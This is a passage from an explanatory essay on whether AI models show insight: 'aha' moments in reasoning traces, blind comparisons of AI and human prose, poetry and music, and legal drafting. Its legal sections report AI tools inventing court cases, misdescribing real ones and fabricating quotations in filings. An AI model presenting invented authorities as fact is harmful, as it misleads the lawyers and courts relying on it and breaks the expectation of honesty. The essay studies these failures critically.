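The researchers call this verification failure and say that it is relatively rare in people. They regard their counts as minimums, because they searched only for exact matches with a listed answer and so missed the same idea in other words. But exact matching can also overcount. A model that lists thirty candidates may include the right one by luck, and a person who did the same would get little credit for insight. The figures show that the model had thought of the right word in many of the cases it got wrong, but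 not how close it was to recognising it.

Recognising a good idea is also a large part of what people ordinarily mean by insight. A lawyer who writes the winning argument in her notes but leaves it out of the brief has not helped her client. Some of this weakness may be easy to correct. When the researchers gave four models a few solved riddles with the reasoning written out, all four did better, though the gain was statistically reliable for only two.

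### "Aha" moments in written reasoning

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to passages in which one of its reasoning models interrupted itself with a word such as "Wait", re-examined its steps and sometimes went on to a correct answer. People began to call these "aha moments". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such changes of approach help. They used reinforcement learning to train small models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. They tested each model repeatedly during training, collecting over a million written solutions, and used GPT-4o to identify those in which the model switched strategy.

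Only 6.3 per cent of the solutions contained a switch. For the main model, 2.6 per cent of solutions with a switch were right, compared with 16.4 per cent of those without. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because more than four-fifths of the solutions with a switch were attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14 per cent with a switch and 33 per cent without. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap narrowed to about 8 percentage points. A model may also switch because an attempt is already going badly. The results are therefore good evidence that switching seldom turned a failing attempt into a correct answer, but weaker evidence that it caused wrong answers.

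Cryptic crosswords are the closest of the three tasks to the puzzles that psychologists use. Their clues are written to suggest a false reading, and *The Penny Drops* uses these crosswords to study insight. The models' crossword solutions were right 20 per cent of the time when they included a switch and 10 per cent when they didn't. But only about a thousand solutions included a switch, and the advantage was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers allowed for differences between clues.

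d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also set a stricter standard for an "aha" moment. Earlier saved versions of the model had to fail on the problem and rarely switch strategy, and at the present stage switching had to go with success:

P(correct | switch) − P(correct) > a chosen threshold

Fewer than 2 per cent of the samples met this standard. It depends partly on the model's training history, which is not part of the psychologists' account, since a student can have an insight about a problem she is seeing for the first time.

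Telling the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so unprompted. When the researchers ran each mathematics problem again with this instruction added, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. About 50,600 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. But accuracy on crosswords, the puzzles that most depend on finding a new reading, rose by less than half a percentage point.

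The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, and the largest model the researchers trained had eight billion. In a smaller check on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, switches were again uncommon and brought no consistent benefit. Both models are now old, and the result may not hold for the large reasoning models of 2026.

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested more recent models on 300 Chinese and 100 English rebuses. A rebus conveys a phrase through the look or position of its parts, as when the word "stand" written above the letter I gives "I understand". The models averaged 0.53 "aha" moments per rebus, compared with 0.03 per problem on the mathematics test that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had used. That test's low count may be partly due to the type of problem, since Metcalfe and Wiebe's students also felt fewer sudden jumps in algebra.

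Guo and colleagues first noted every apparent "aha", such as a "wait", a failed check or a new answer. They counted it as a real change of approach only if four things were true:

- the model had already taken a position
- something identifiable prompted the change
- the model revised a central part of its reasoning
- it based the revision on evidence in the puzzle.

The share of apparent "ahas" that passed ranged from 14.7 per cent for Kimi K2.6 to 67.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is hard to rank the models by these figures, because GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged about 105 characters per puzzle, roughly one sentence, while Kimi K3's ran to over 19,000. A model that shows only a short summary will show fewer false starts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 19.5 per cent of the rebuses. Qwen 3.8 Max solved the most, 57.2 per cent, and 44.3 per cent of its apparent "ahas" passed. Guo and colleagues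 collected many of the puzzles from public sources, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from a right answer whether the puzzle was in a model's training data.

When a change of approach led to a better answer or a better reading of the clues, the models failed to keep the improvement in 7.7 to 60.2 per cent of cases. Doubao 2.1 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the highest rate, losing 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found. This is similar to the dropped answers in the Japanese riddles, though here too the evidence consists of what the models wrote.

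Written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Guo and colleagues accept that their method can't establish whether anything like an "aha" happens inside a model, and that a model could change its approach without writing anything about it. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that their own finding holds either way. If the steps are accurate, the model found the right answer and rejected it. If the model composed them afterwards as a justification, it still failed to recognise the right answer when it wrote it down. That is a fair defence of a claim about output, but it leaves open whether the model ever represented the riddle in a new way, and no written answer or working could show that the model experienced anything.

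Experimenters can learn more by changing a model's written reasoning and seeing how its answer changes. Guo and colleagues took 60 cases in which Qwen 3.7 Plus had identified a conflict in its reasoning but still favoured a wrong answer. When the model continued from its earlier reasoning, it kept the wrong answer 57 per cent of the time. When the researchers deleted that reasoning and left only the puzzle and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict, it kept the wrong answer 25 per cent of the time. The written reasoning therefore made the model more likely to keep its wrong answer.

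People often solve a problem after putting it aside, and deleting the text is a crude way to make a model do the same. The deletion made Qwen drop the wrong answer much more often than it led Qwen to the right one. Right answers rose only from 10 to 18 per cent of cases. The deletion also made Qwen more likely to abandon answers that had been right.

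## Writing and music compared with human work

Poems and sonatas have no answer keys, unlike rebuses and riddles, so researchers have to ask readers and listeners how good a machine's writing or music is. Most use blind comparisons, in which they can ask judges which piece the machine made or which piece is better. A machine may do well on one question and badly on the other.

### News and philosophy from GPT-3

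GPT-3's developers tested whether people could tell its news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines and sub-headings from a news website, showed GPT-3 three earlier articles as examples, and had it write about 200 words for each headline. A program picked the outputs, so nobody could choose the best ones. About 80 Americans then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. People were also right 52 per cent of the time with articles of around 500 words.

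Only 12 per cent of readers recognised GPT-3's article about the United Methodist Church splitting over gay marriage as machine-written, their worst result on any article. The article stated that the church had split once before, in 1968, when a tenth of its members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, the Evangelical United Brethren merged with the Methodists that year. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, so it could only write what such an article would plausibly contain. The test did not measure a reporter's main skill, which is finding out what happened.

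Imaginative writing avoids this problem because its events are invented. In *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer's Turing Test?*, Elkins and Chun (2020) thought that GPT-3 sometimes failed at the simplest linguistic tasks but could excel at harder ones, such as imitating an author or writing philosophically. They relied mainly on their own judgement, and they knew that a machine had written the text.

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, ran a stricter test in philosophy. They took the original GPT-3, a text predictor that had not been trained on human ratings, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness and free will. Dennett wrote answers to ten questions, and the researchers collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded answers that were too short,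 and two for other reasons, but never chose one for its quality. The judges saw all five answers and had to pick Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled what Dennett might say. The paid participants, most of whom had never heard of him, instead rated how much it resembled what a human philosopher might say.

| Judges | Picked Dennett's answer | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, model |
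|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| 302 readers of a philosophy blog | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 paid participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The researchers had expected the experts to score at least 80 per cent. One way to interpret their score of 51 per cent is to assume that an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or guesses among all five.

recognised + (1 − recognised) ÷ 5 = 0.51, so recognised ≈ 0.39

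On this rough assumption, the experts recognised Dennett's answer about four times in ten. They would have been right about 69 per cent of the time if they had chosen between his answer and a single machine answer, so their score looks low partly because each question included four machine answers.

Some of the experts' successes came from a trivial clue. Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used surnames, and the experts did best on those two questions. Their mistakes on the question of whether people have free will are more revealing. Dennett replied that anyone who can ask for reasons and consider whether they are persuasive already has a kind of freedom they would hate to lose. Eight experts chose this answer. Eleven chose one from the model, which called the question huge and complex and mentioned freedom from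 physical constraint as one kind of freedom. The model's response is a convincing imitation that fits Dennett's known views and could open a lecture, but it contains less philosophy than his own reply because it never answers the question.

The paid participants were even easier to satisfy. They gave a rating of 3.59 to an answer that called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe", while the experts gave it 1.20. The model was not simply copying Dennett's writings, because the longer word sequences it shared with them were mostly stock phrases and book titles.

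### Literary prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to judge whether text by human writers or AI models was better. Nearly all of the 28 writers were students or graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Both groups received the same brief, which contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a passage the author had written. The writers earned $75 for each piece and had no deadline.

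In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage to be imitated. Readers then compared a human version and a machine version of the same passage. These readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. The table gives the chance that a reader chose the machine's version.

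| Question and readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written: general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style: trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style: general readers | 51% | 80% |

The study's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For the trained writers' view of quality after fine-tuning, the ratio is 1.87. It compares the odds that the machine's version wins with the odds that the human version wins. Each of these is the inverse of the other, so the machine's odds are the square root of 1.87, or about 1.37 to 1, which is a 58 per cent chance. (The figures for the prompted models come from the same calculation.)

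*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same experiment but scores each pair by majority vote, which makes a preference look stronger. If each of three judges has a 73 per cent chance of preferring the human version, the majority will prefer it about 83 per cent of the time. The paper reports that figure for the trained writers and the prompted models.

Fine-tuning, which trained the model to predict more text, reversed the trained writers' preference. The prompted models were chatbots, and Lu and colleagues had found that training from human ratings makes models' wording less original. The writers may therefore have been objecting more to the usual chatbot style than to the limits of text prediction. Results from a program that detects machine-written text support this. It flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned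 ones, and among the prompted passages, the trained writers were least likely to choose those it rated most machine-like. However, clichés accounted for only about 16 per cent of that effect, and all three features the researchers measured together accounted for about 25 per cent, so most of what the writers disliked remains unidentified.

The contest was uneven in how much text each side had to work from. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as the brief contained, while the writers had the brief and whatever they remembered of the author, although they could choose whom to imitate. The second round also rests on only 30 machine passages, one per author, each compared with three human versions. A few lucky passages are unlikely to explain the result, since readers as a whole preferred the machine's writing for 28 of the 30 authors.

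The famous authors did not compete, because readers might have recognised their passages. The 58 per cent figure therefore comes from comparing a model with talented writers near the start of their careers, working in somebody else's voice. That is a reasonable standard of skilled work, but a lower one than a comparison with Nobel laureates would set. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz that *The New York Times* published in March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers took part and 54 per cent preferred the machine's prose. The participants were self-selected, and the margin is small.

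### Why trained and general readers disagree

Both groups had to explain their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers tended to reward passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace was known for very long sentences. The trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, characters' motives, and what a particular image contributed. They also marked down prose that explained what the dialogue had already made clear.

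The trained writers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the trained writers' agreement on quality was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. The general readers' agreement was 0.08 and 0.12, so their overall preference for the machine is an average of very different individual preferences.

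Poetry shows a similar pattern. In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the style of famous poets. Berens's *Can you only GenAI your way to the middle?* describes their online quiz, which mixes five of these poems with five real ones. Non-expert readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart and tended to prefer ChatGPT's poems. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real ones for a machine's incoherence.

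*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) argues that such conflicting results come partly from averaging ratings as if each text had one true quality. It groups readers by the features they reward, and one group, mostly lay readers, values readable prose with varied vocabulary. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short stories in Spanish, also found that judgements varied with expertise and reading habits. It attributes this to some readers being more likely to notice allusions to other works.

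Some of the experts' agreement may reflect a shared taste, since nearly all of the trained writers came through similar American programmes. But whether a passage contains an allusion is not a matter of taste, and a reader who misses one misses part of the work. Readability is also a virtue, and it matters more in a letter to a patient than in a novel by Wallace. Experts can rely on it too. After learning that she had preferred machine-written passages, one of the writers said that she had been "looking primarily for just readability".

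### Notes as tokens and songs as sound

A network can learn to predict music the same way it learns to predict text, once the notes are turned into tokens. OpenAI did this in 2019 with MuseNet, a network of the same general design as GPT-2. It learned from MIDI files, which record the notes each instrument plays and their timing but not the sound. One token might stand for "piano, medium volume, middle C", the next for a short wait, and the next for the same note at zero volume, which ends it. A chord is several notes with no wait between them. Extra tokens at the start named a composer and a set of instruments, so a user could ask for piano music in the style of Chopin.

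Generators such as Suno produce a finished recording, usually with a singer, from a description or a set of lyrics. Recorded sound is much harder to predict piece by piece, because one channel of a three-minute song at CD quality contains nearly eight million numbers. Audio generators therefore usually work on a compressed version, which a separate network turns back into sound. Some predict the compressed version one token after another, as GPT-3 does with text. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines a whole passage over many steps. Suno has published little about its current design. A diffusion system can revise the beginning of a passage while it is still generating the end, so it does not improvise in the sense that GPT-3 does.

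This difference also affects what a listening test measures. A piece by MuseNet is like a score, and someone else decides how it will sound. A recording from Suno combines work normally done by a composer, a singer, several players and a studio engineer. A listener who enjoys it may be responding to a convincing voice on an ordinary tune.

### EMI and Hofstadter's worry

People had the same argument about music long before GPT-3. In the 1980s David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began writing a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. Cope supplied scores by one composer, and the program cut them into short segments. It labelled each segment by its role in the phrase, such as building tension or bringing the phrase to rest, and searched for small patterns that recurred across several works. It then assembled new pieces by keeping those patterns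 and joining segments whose notes led smoothly from one to the next. MuseNet had to learn from examples what Cope had written into EMI's rules.

In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in Bach's style: one by Bach, one by the computer program EMI, and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. Most of the audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. Because they heard only one piece from each, the result may reflect those three pieces more than the three composers, but the difference was not obvious to most of the listeners.

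In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to compose like Chopin or Bach would have to make its own way through the world and feel what it met there. The composing program EMI did neither, yet when Hofstadter played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano, he found it expressive. Many musicians in his lecture audiences mistook EMI's work for Chopin's. Hofstadter feared that Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had thought, but he took some comfort in knowing that EMI could work only because Chopin had already composed.

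That comfort is better founded than the fear. Chopin discovered which turns of harmony move people, and those turns still work when a program reuses them. A listener's emotion is therefore good evidence that the pattern is moving, but not of how the program found it. But much skilled human composition also reuses such discoveries, so Hofstadter's point does not distinguish EMI from a competent composer of film music.

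Recent listening tests have mostly repeated the Oregon question with more people. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to each of 9,000 people in eight countries and asked which ones were entirely machine-made. The streaming service Deezer, which commissioned the survey, announced that 97 per cent could not tell. Someone guessing at random would mislabel at least one of three tracks seven times in eight, so if one mistake counted as failure, guessing alone would produce most of that figure. The survey also tested only whether people could identify the music's origin. Listeners may fail to identify a machine-made song because it is good, or because much of the human music they hear is equally formulaic.

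### From "judges cannot tell" to "comparable skill"

The inference is weakest for long works. A 450-word passage needs no plot and doesn't have to prepare for an event 200 pages later. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models they tested could not by themselves sustain plot, theme and quality over many thousands of words. They defend using short excerpts by arguing that novelists also work passage by passage, and that a voice that fails for a page will fail for a book. That is true, but novelists also write each passage with the rest of the book in mind, and readers of an isolated passage cannot judge how well they have done so. This objection is weaker for lyric poems and songs, which are complete works at that length.

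Selected examples are another weak basis for the inference. In *Language & Coding Creativity*, Murati begins her case for GPT-3 with lines from a poem about Maxwell's equations in the style of Pablo Neruda, which compare them to music "played on a harp made of vacuum". The line is good, but even if only one poem in twenty were good, someone who generated 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Cope likewise chose which of EMI's pieces the public heard. Poets also throw away bad drafts, but choosing which to keep is part of their own skill. When a person picks the best of a machine's poems, the result reflects the skill of both. Schwitzgebel and colleagues avoided this problem, and so did the test of GPT-3's news articles.

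Who chose the subject of the work also matters. One passage in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment imitated Marilynne Robinson. The human and machine versions both describe a longed-for berry, a statue of a woman, and Lot's wife, because Robinson's original does. The fine-tuned model wrote that a missing woman's absence was "so full of longing it became a presence of its own", and an expert judge praised the sentence's rhythm. Its idea, that longing can supply what it lacks, was already in Robinson's material. Since the human writer had the same material, the experiment compared their execution fairly, but it could not show whether either would have come up with the idea.

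Skilled work can follow another person's plan. A film composer writes to fit scenes that someone else has shot, and a ghostwriter tells someone else's life story. For work of this kind, the results are good evidence that a suitably trained model can match capable people over a few hundred words. They are much weaker evidence of insight in the ordinary sense, because the instructions often contained the most important thing to grasp.

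### Nguyen and the measurement of art

People may choose poor aims for a machine. In the 2020 symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen said he had no objection in principle to machines making art, but worried about what companies would train them to make. To teach a model to produce good art, a company needs a way to sort millions of examples into good and bad. It will therefore use what it can count easily, such as clicks, likes or hours watched.

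Nguyen gives the example of Netflix, which commissioned *House of Cards* because it predicted from its data that customers would watch it. Hours of viewing are easy to record, but it is harder to record whether a drama has helped someone see a situation from another person's emotional perspective, and the answer varies from viewer to viewer. Nguyen draws on the political scientist James Scott, who argued that large institutions can manage only what their standard measures capture. He thinks this is already making games worse, because developers can measure how addictive a game is much more easily than whether it gives players room for creativity. A model trained on such measures would become very good at holding people's attention rather than at offering them emotional insight or room for creativity.

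The fact that people made *House of Cards* only partly supports the reply that the fault lies with institutions rather than machines. A screenwriter hired to keep viewers watching can still include a scene because it is true to life, whereas training pushes a model only towards what its developers reward.

A better reply is that the training material can reflect fine judgements that a company cannot count. Nguyen thought that developers could not hand-pick such large collections for subtle qualities, but fine-tuning can use a smaller collection. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the works of 30 authors, chosen with help from doctoral students in literature. Each author's books reflected thousands of decisions about what to keep and what to cut. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81. The trained writers, who judged by more than ease of reading,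 slightly preferred the result to their colleagues' work.

This shows that developers can aim at something richer than clicks, but it doesn't give them a reason to. General readers already preferred the prompted models' prose to the human writers' while trained writers still strongly preferred the human versions, so a company that judged its models by general readers' votes would have seen no need to improve them.

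## Legal briefs and legal reasoning

A brief is the written argument a lawyer gives a court. Judges can look up every case it cites, so a brief, unlike a novel, can read very well and still fail. This makes legal work a good test of whether a model that drafts well is also reliable.

### What a brief requires

In an invented dispute, a baker buys an oven under a contract that requires her to report any defect in writing within 14 days of delivery. The oven fails in its first week. She sends the salesman a text message on day 12 and a letter on day 20. The supplier refuses a refund because the letter was late, and she sues.

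Her lawyer has to find earlier decisions on whether a text message counts as written notice, then apply their rule to the facts. If the supplier relies on a case in which a text message did not count, the lawyer can distinguish that case by showing that it differs in a way that matters. Perhaps the contract there required notice to go to a named address, and the baker's contract does not. The lawyer must also choose what to argue. If the supplier's own engineer inspected the oven on day 11 and wrote a report on the fault, the best argument may be that the supplier already had a written record of it. The lawyer also signs the brief and is responsible to the court for its truth.

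| Step | What resembles continuing a pattern | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Finding authority | Knowing what sort of case lawyers cite about notice | Whether each case exists and is still good law |
| Fitting facts to the rule | Stating the rule and then the facts in the usual way | What the text message said and when the oven arrived |
| Distinguishing a precedent | Thinking of likely differences, such as a named address | The wording of both contracts |
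| Choosing what to argue | Ranking the familiar arguments | Whether there is an engineer's report, and what is in it |
| Answering for the brief | Nothing | All of the above |

A model given only the baker's summary could write a persuasive paragraph for each of the first four steps, but it would have no information about the engineer. Given the whole file, it might find the report sooner than a tired lawyer would. Seeing why the report matters is the part of this dispute that comes closest to insight in the ordinary sense.

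### Exams, trials and blind comparisons

The first results to attract wide attention came from exams. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam. Eric Martínez later pointed out that the comparison relied on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that GPT-4 would rank below the 69th percentile of July candidates overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Bar exams also supply the facts, so they test only part of what the baker's lawyer does.

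In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students realistic legal tasks, let some of them use GPT-4, and graded the results blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a research tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. According to the law school magazine Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint, with two done without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The researchers randomised which tool went with which task.

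Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by a statistically significant 50 to 130 per cent. At the same quality, a 130 per cent gain means finishing a ten-hour job in a little over four hours. The tools were especially useful for complex tasks, including persuasive letters. The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis, while Vincent did not increase hallucinations, which are false material that a model presents as fact.

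This is strong evidence that the tools help, but the students in every group were responsible for the final draft. A co-author of the study argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that what matters is whether lawyers who use AI outperform comparable lawyers who don't. That is the right question for a law firm, but Premise 3 compares the model's work with a skilled person's, and a good draft from a student with o1-preview may combine the model's argument with the student's corrections. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports an overall improvement of nearly 60 per cent in a later trial with about 100 students. Schwarcz, who also worked on that trial, thinks the tools helped students understand the governing law, in which case part of the improvement was the students' own.

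OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people more directly, using tasks from 44 occupations, including law. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people, usually spending over an hour on each comparison. The best of seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human expert's work 47.6 per cent of the time.

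That figure covers every occupation, and only five of the 220 tasks were for lawyers, so it is weak evidence about legal work. The comparisons were also not fully blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Even so, nearly matching experienced professionals on a day's work is harder than beating students.

OpenAI's models improved steadily up to 2025, and current systems would probably score higher. But *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an October study that uses the GDPval tasks, replaces the expert judges with a small Gemini model. Three candidate judges, all models, agreed with one another on 72 to 77 per cent of comparisons. Models can agree because they share biases, so this doesn't show that an experienced lawyer would agree with them.

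GDPval also gives the model everything it needs at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs people often have to work out what the task is, and they found that the models did worse when given less context. In the baker's dispute, a GDPval-style task would include the engineer's report, whereas a practising lawyer would have to think to ask the baker whether anyone had inspected the oven.

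### Models as judges

A lawyer choosing between arguments has to predict which one will persuade the court. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether GPT-4o decides cases as judges do. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions, which differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

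Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, whereas sympathy, rather than precedent, influenced the professional judges. Posner and Saran tried unsuccessfully to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, and they call it a formalist judge.

Nobody can score this experiment for accuracy, because lawyers disagree about how much sympathy should count. If judges ought to apply precedent and ignore the defendant's character, GPT-4o did the job better than the judges did. But the result counts against premise 2, because here the model behaved like beginners rather than experts. It also suggests that a lawyer who relied on GPT-4o to predict a court's reaction might leave out the facts most likely to persuade the judge. One simulated appeal and one old model can't establish how current systems would decide, though Posner argued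 in a later lecture that models are unlikely to replace human judges soon (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

### Why models invent cases

An American case citation has a fixed form, with the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. This form appears constantly in legal text, so a model trained on that text learns it very well, but the numbers for a little-known case may appear only once or twice. When the model reaches the page number, it spreads its probability over many numbers that would fit, and the sampling procedure picks one.

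Suppose a citation has four details that the model must reproduce from its training data. The model assigns each correct detail a probability of 0.99 if the case is famous and 0.3 if it is obscure.

famous case: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96

obscure case: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.008

A GPT-3-style model will almost always get an obscure citation wrong, but the citation will look as correct as a famous one. The text-prediction loss does little to prevent these errors because it gives page numbers no extra weight.

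A model can fabricate a whole case in the same way. If it has just written that courts accept text messages as written notice, a citation is most likely to come next in a brief, whether or not any court has said so. The model then generates two plausible surnames and a plausible year. To avoid this, it would have to write something like "I know of no such case", which lawyers seldom write in the briefs it was trained on.

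Post-training can reward a model for answering "I don't know", and newer models seem to invent less. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* report on an analysis that repeated old prompts on 20 models. The latest models rarely or never cited nonexistent academic sources. The analysis has not been peer-reviewed, and it covered academic papers rather than court decisions.

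Retrieval is the other main remedy. A research tool such as Vincent first searches a collection of real legal documents, then adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. The model can then copy a citation from the prompt, which is much easier than reconstructing it from training. The tool can also check automatically whether a cited case is in the collection. But the search may return the wrong case, and even if it returns the right one, the model may misread it. In the baker's dispute, a tool could cite a real decision on text messages but overlook that the contract in that case said nothing about writing.

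Such errors were common when Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading legal research tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives rates of 17 to 33 per cent, citing a 2025 article. These rates include answers that misstated the law or cited a real source for something it did not support, so they don't measure how often the tools invented cases. They are also too old to describe the tools now on sale. Court decisions show that the problem still exists, but not how common it is. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. A database of court decisions kept by Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, lists another decision from that month, in which a Californian court fined a lawyer $2,500 for three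 invented cases, and names Lexis's Protégé as the tool.

### The count in the courts

Damien Charlotin's database is the best-known record of hallucinations in legal filings. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), in which a lawyer used ChatGPT and cited ten invented cases. The database held about 712 decisions by the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

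However, the number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding old decisions. The 2026 figures and the 712 earlier decisions add up to 2,102, so roughly 230 of the current total must be older decisions he added later, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

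He doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI and checked properly, so the database can't provide an error rate. It also includes people representing themselves, who were involved in 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted in October 2026, while lawyers were involved in 587. But the number involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

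Invented cases are only the most conspicuous kind of error. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent misdescribed real cases, and 20 per cent were false quotations. Opposing lawyers can find an invented case with one search, but they have to read a real case to discover that it was misdescribed. As invented cases become rarer, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to catch.

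In *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, which did not prevent the errors, but had never checked the citations himself. After he filed two more documents with false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs.

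Judges and prosecutors have made the same mistake. In October 2026, an American appeals court took a case about teaching in Mississippi's schools away from the judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) says that his order cited a nonexistent decision, contained invented parts of the disputed law and relied on statements from people who did not exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search.

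Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes an English case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Such a statement is useful to a court only if it is what the witness has to say, even if a better-written one would be more moving.

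### Drafting, reliability and responsibility

Premise 3 is close to true for drafting alone. Given the facts and a clear request, models from 2025 produced work that experienced professionals often rated as highly as their peers', though there is little evidence on lawyers specifically. The trials with students suggest that the models can contribute analysis as well as polish.

Models can be less reliable than lawyers when citing cases. Lawyers have always misread cases and misquoted judges, but a competent lawyer who works from the law reports finds a case before she cites it, so she has no reason to invent one. A model can write a citation without first finding a case. One invented case can outweigh 59 good ones, since a judge who finds it will doubt the rest of the brief. A fair comparison should allow the model retrieval and automatic checks, which reduce this risk, but researchers still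 need to measure how often a model with these aids describes the law correctly.

Courts hold people responsible for a draft, whatever its quality. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, another New York case from October 2026, a lawyer cited a case that AI had invented. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) explains that the judge found the lawyer had broken the rule that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on, but imposed no penalty. A model could read those authorities faster than any lawyer, but a court could not fine it or suspend it from practice.

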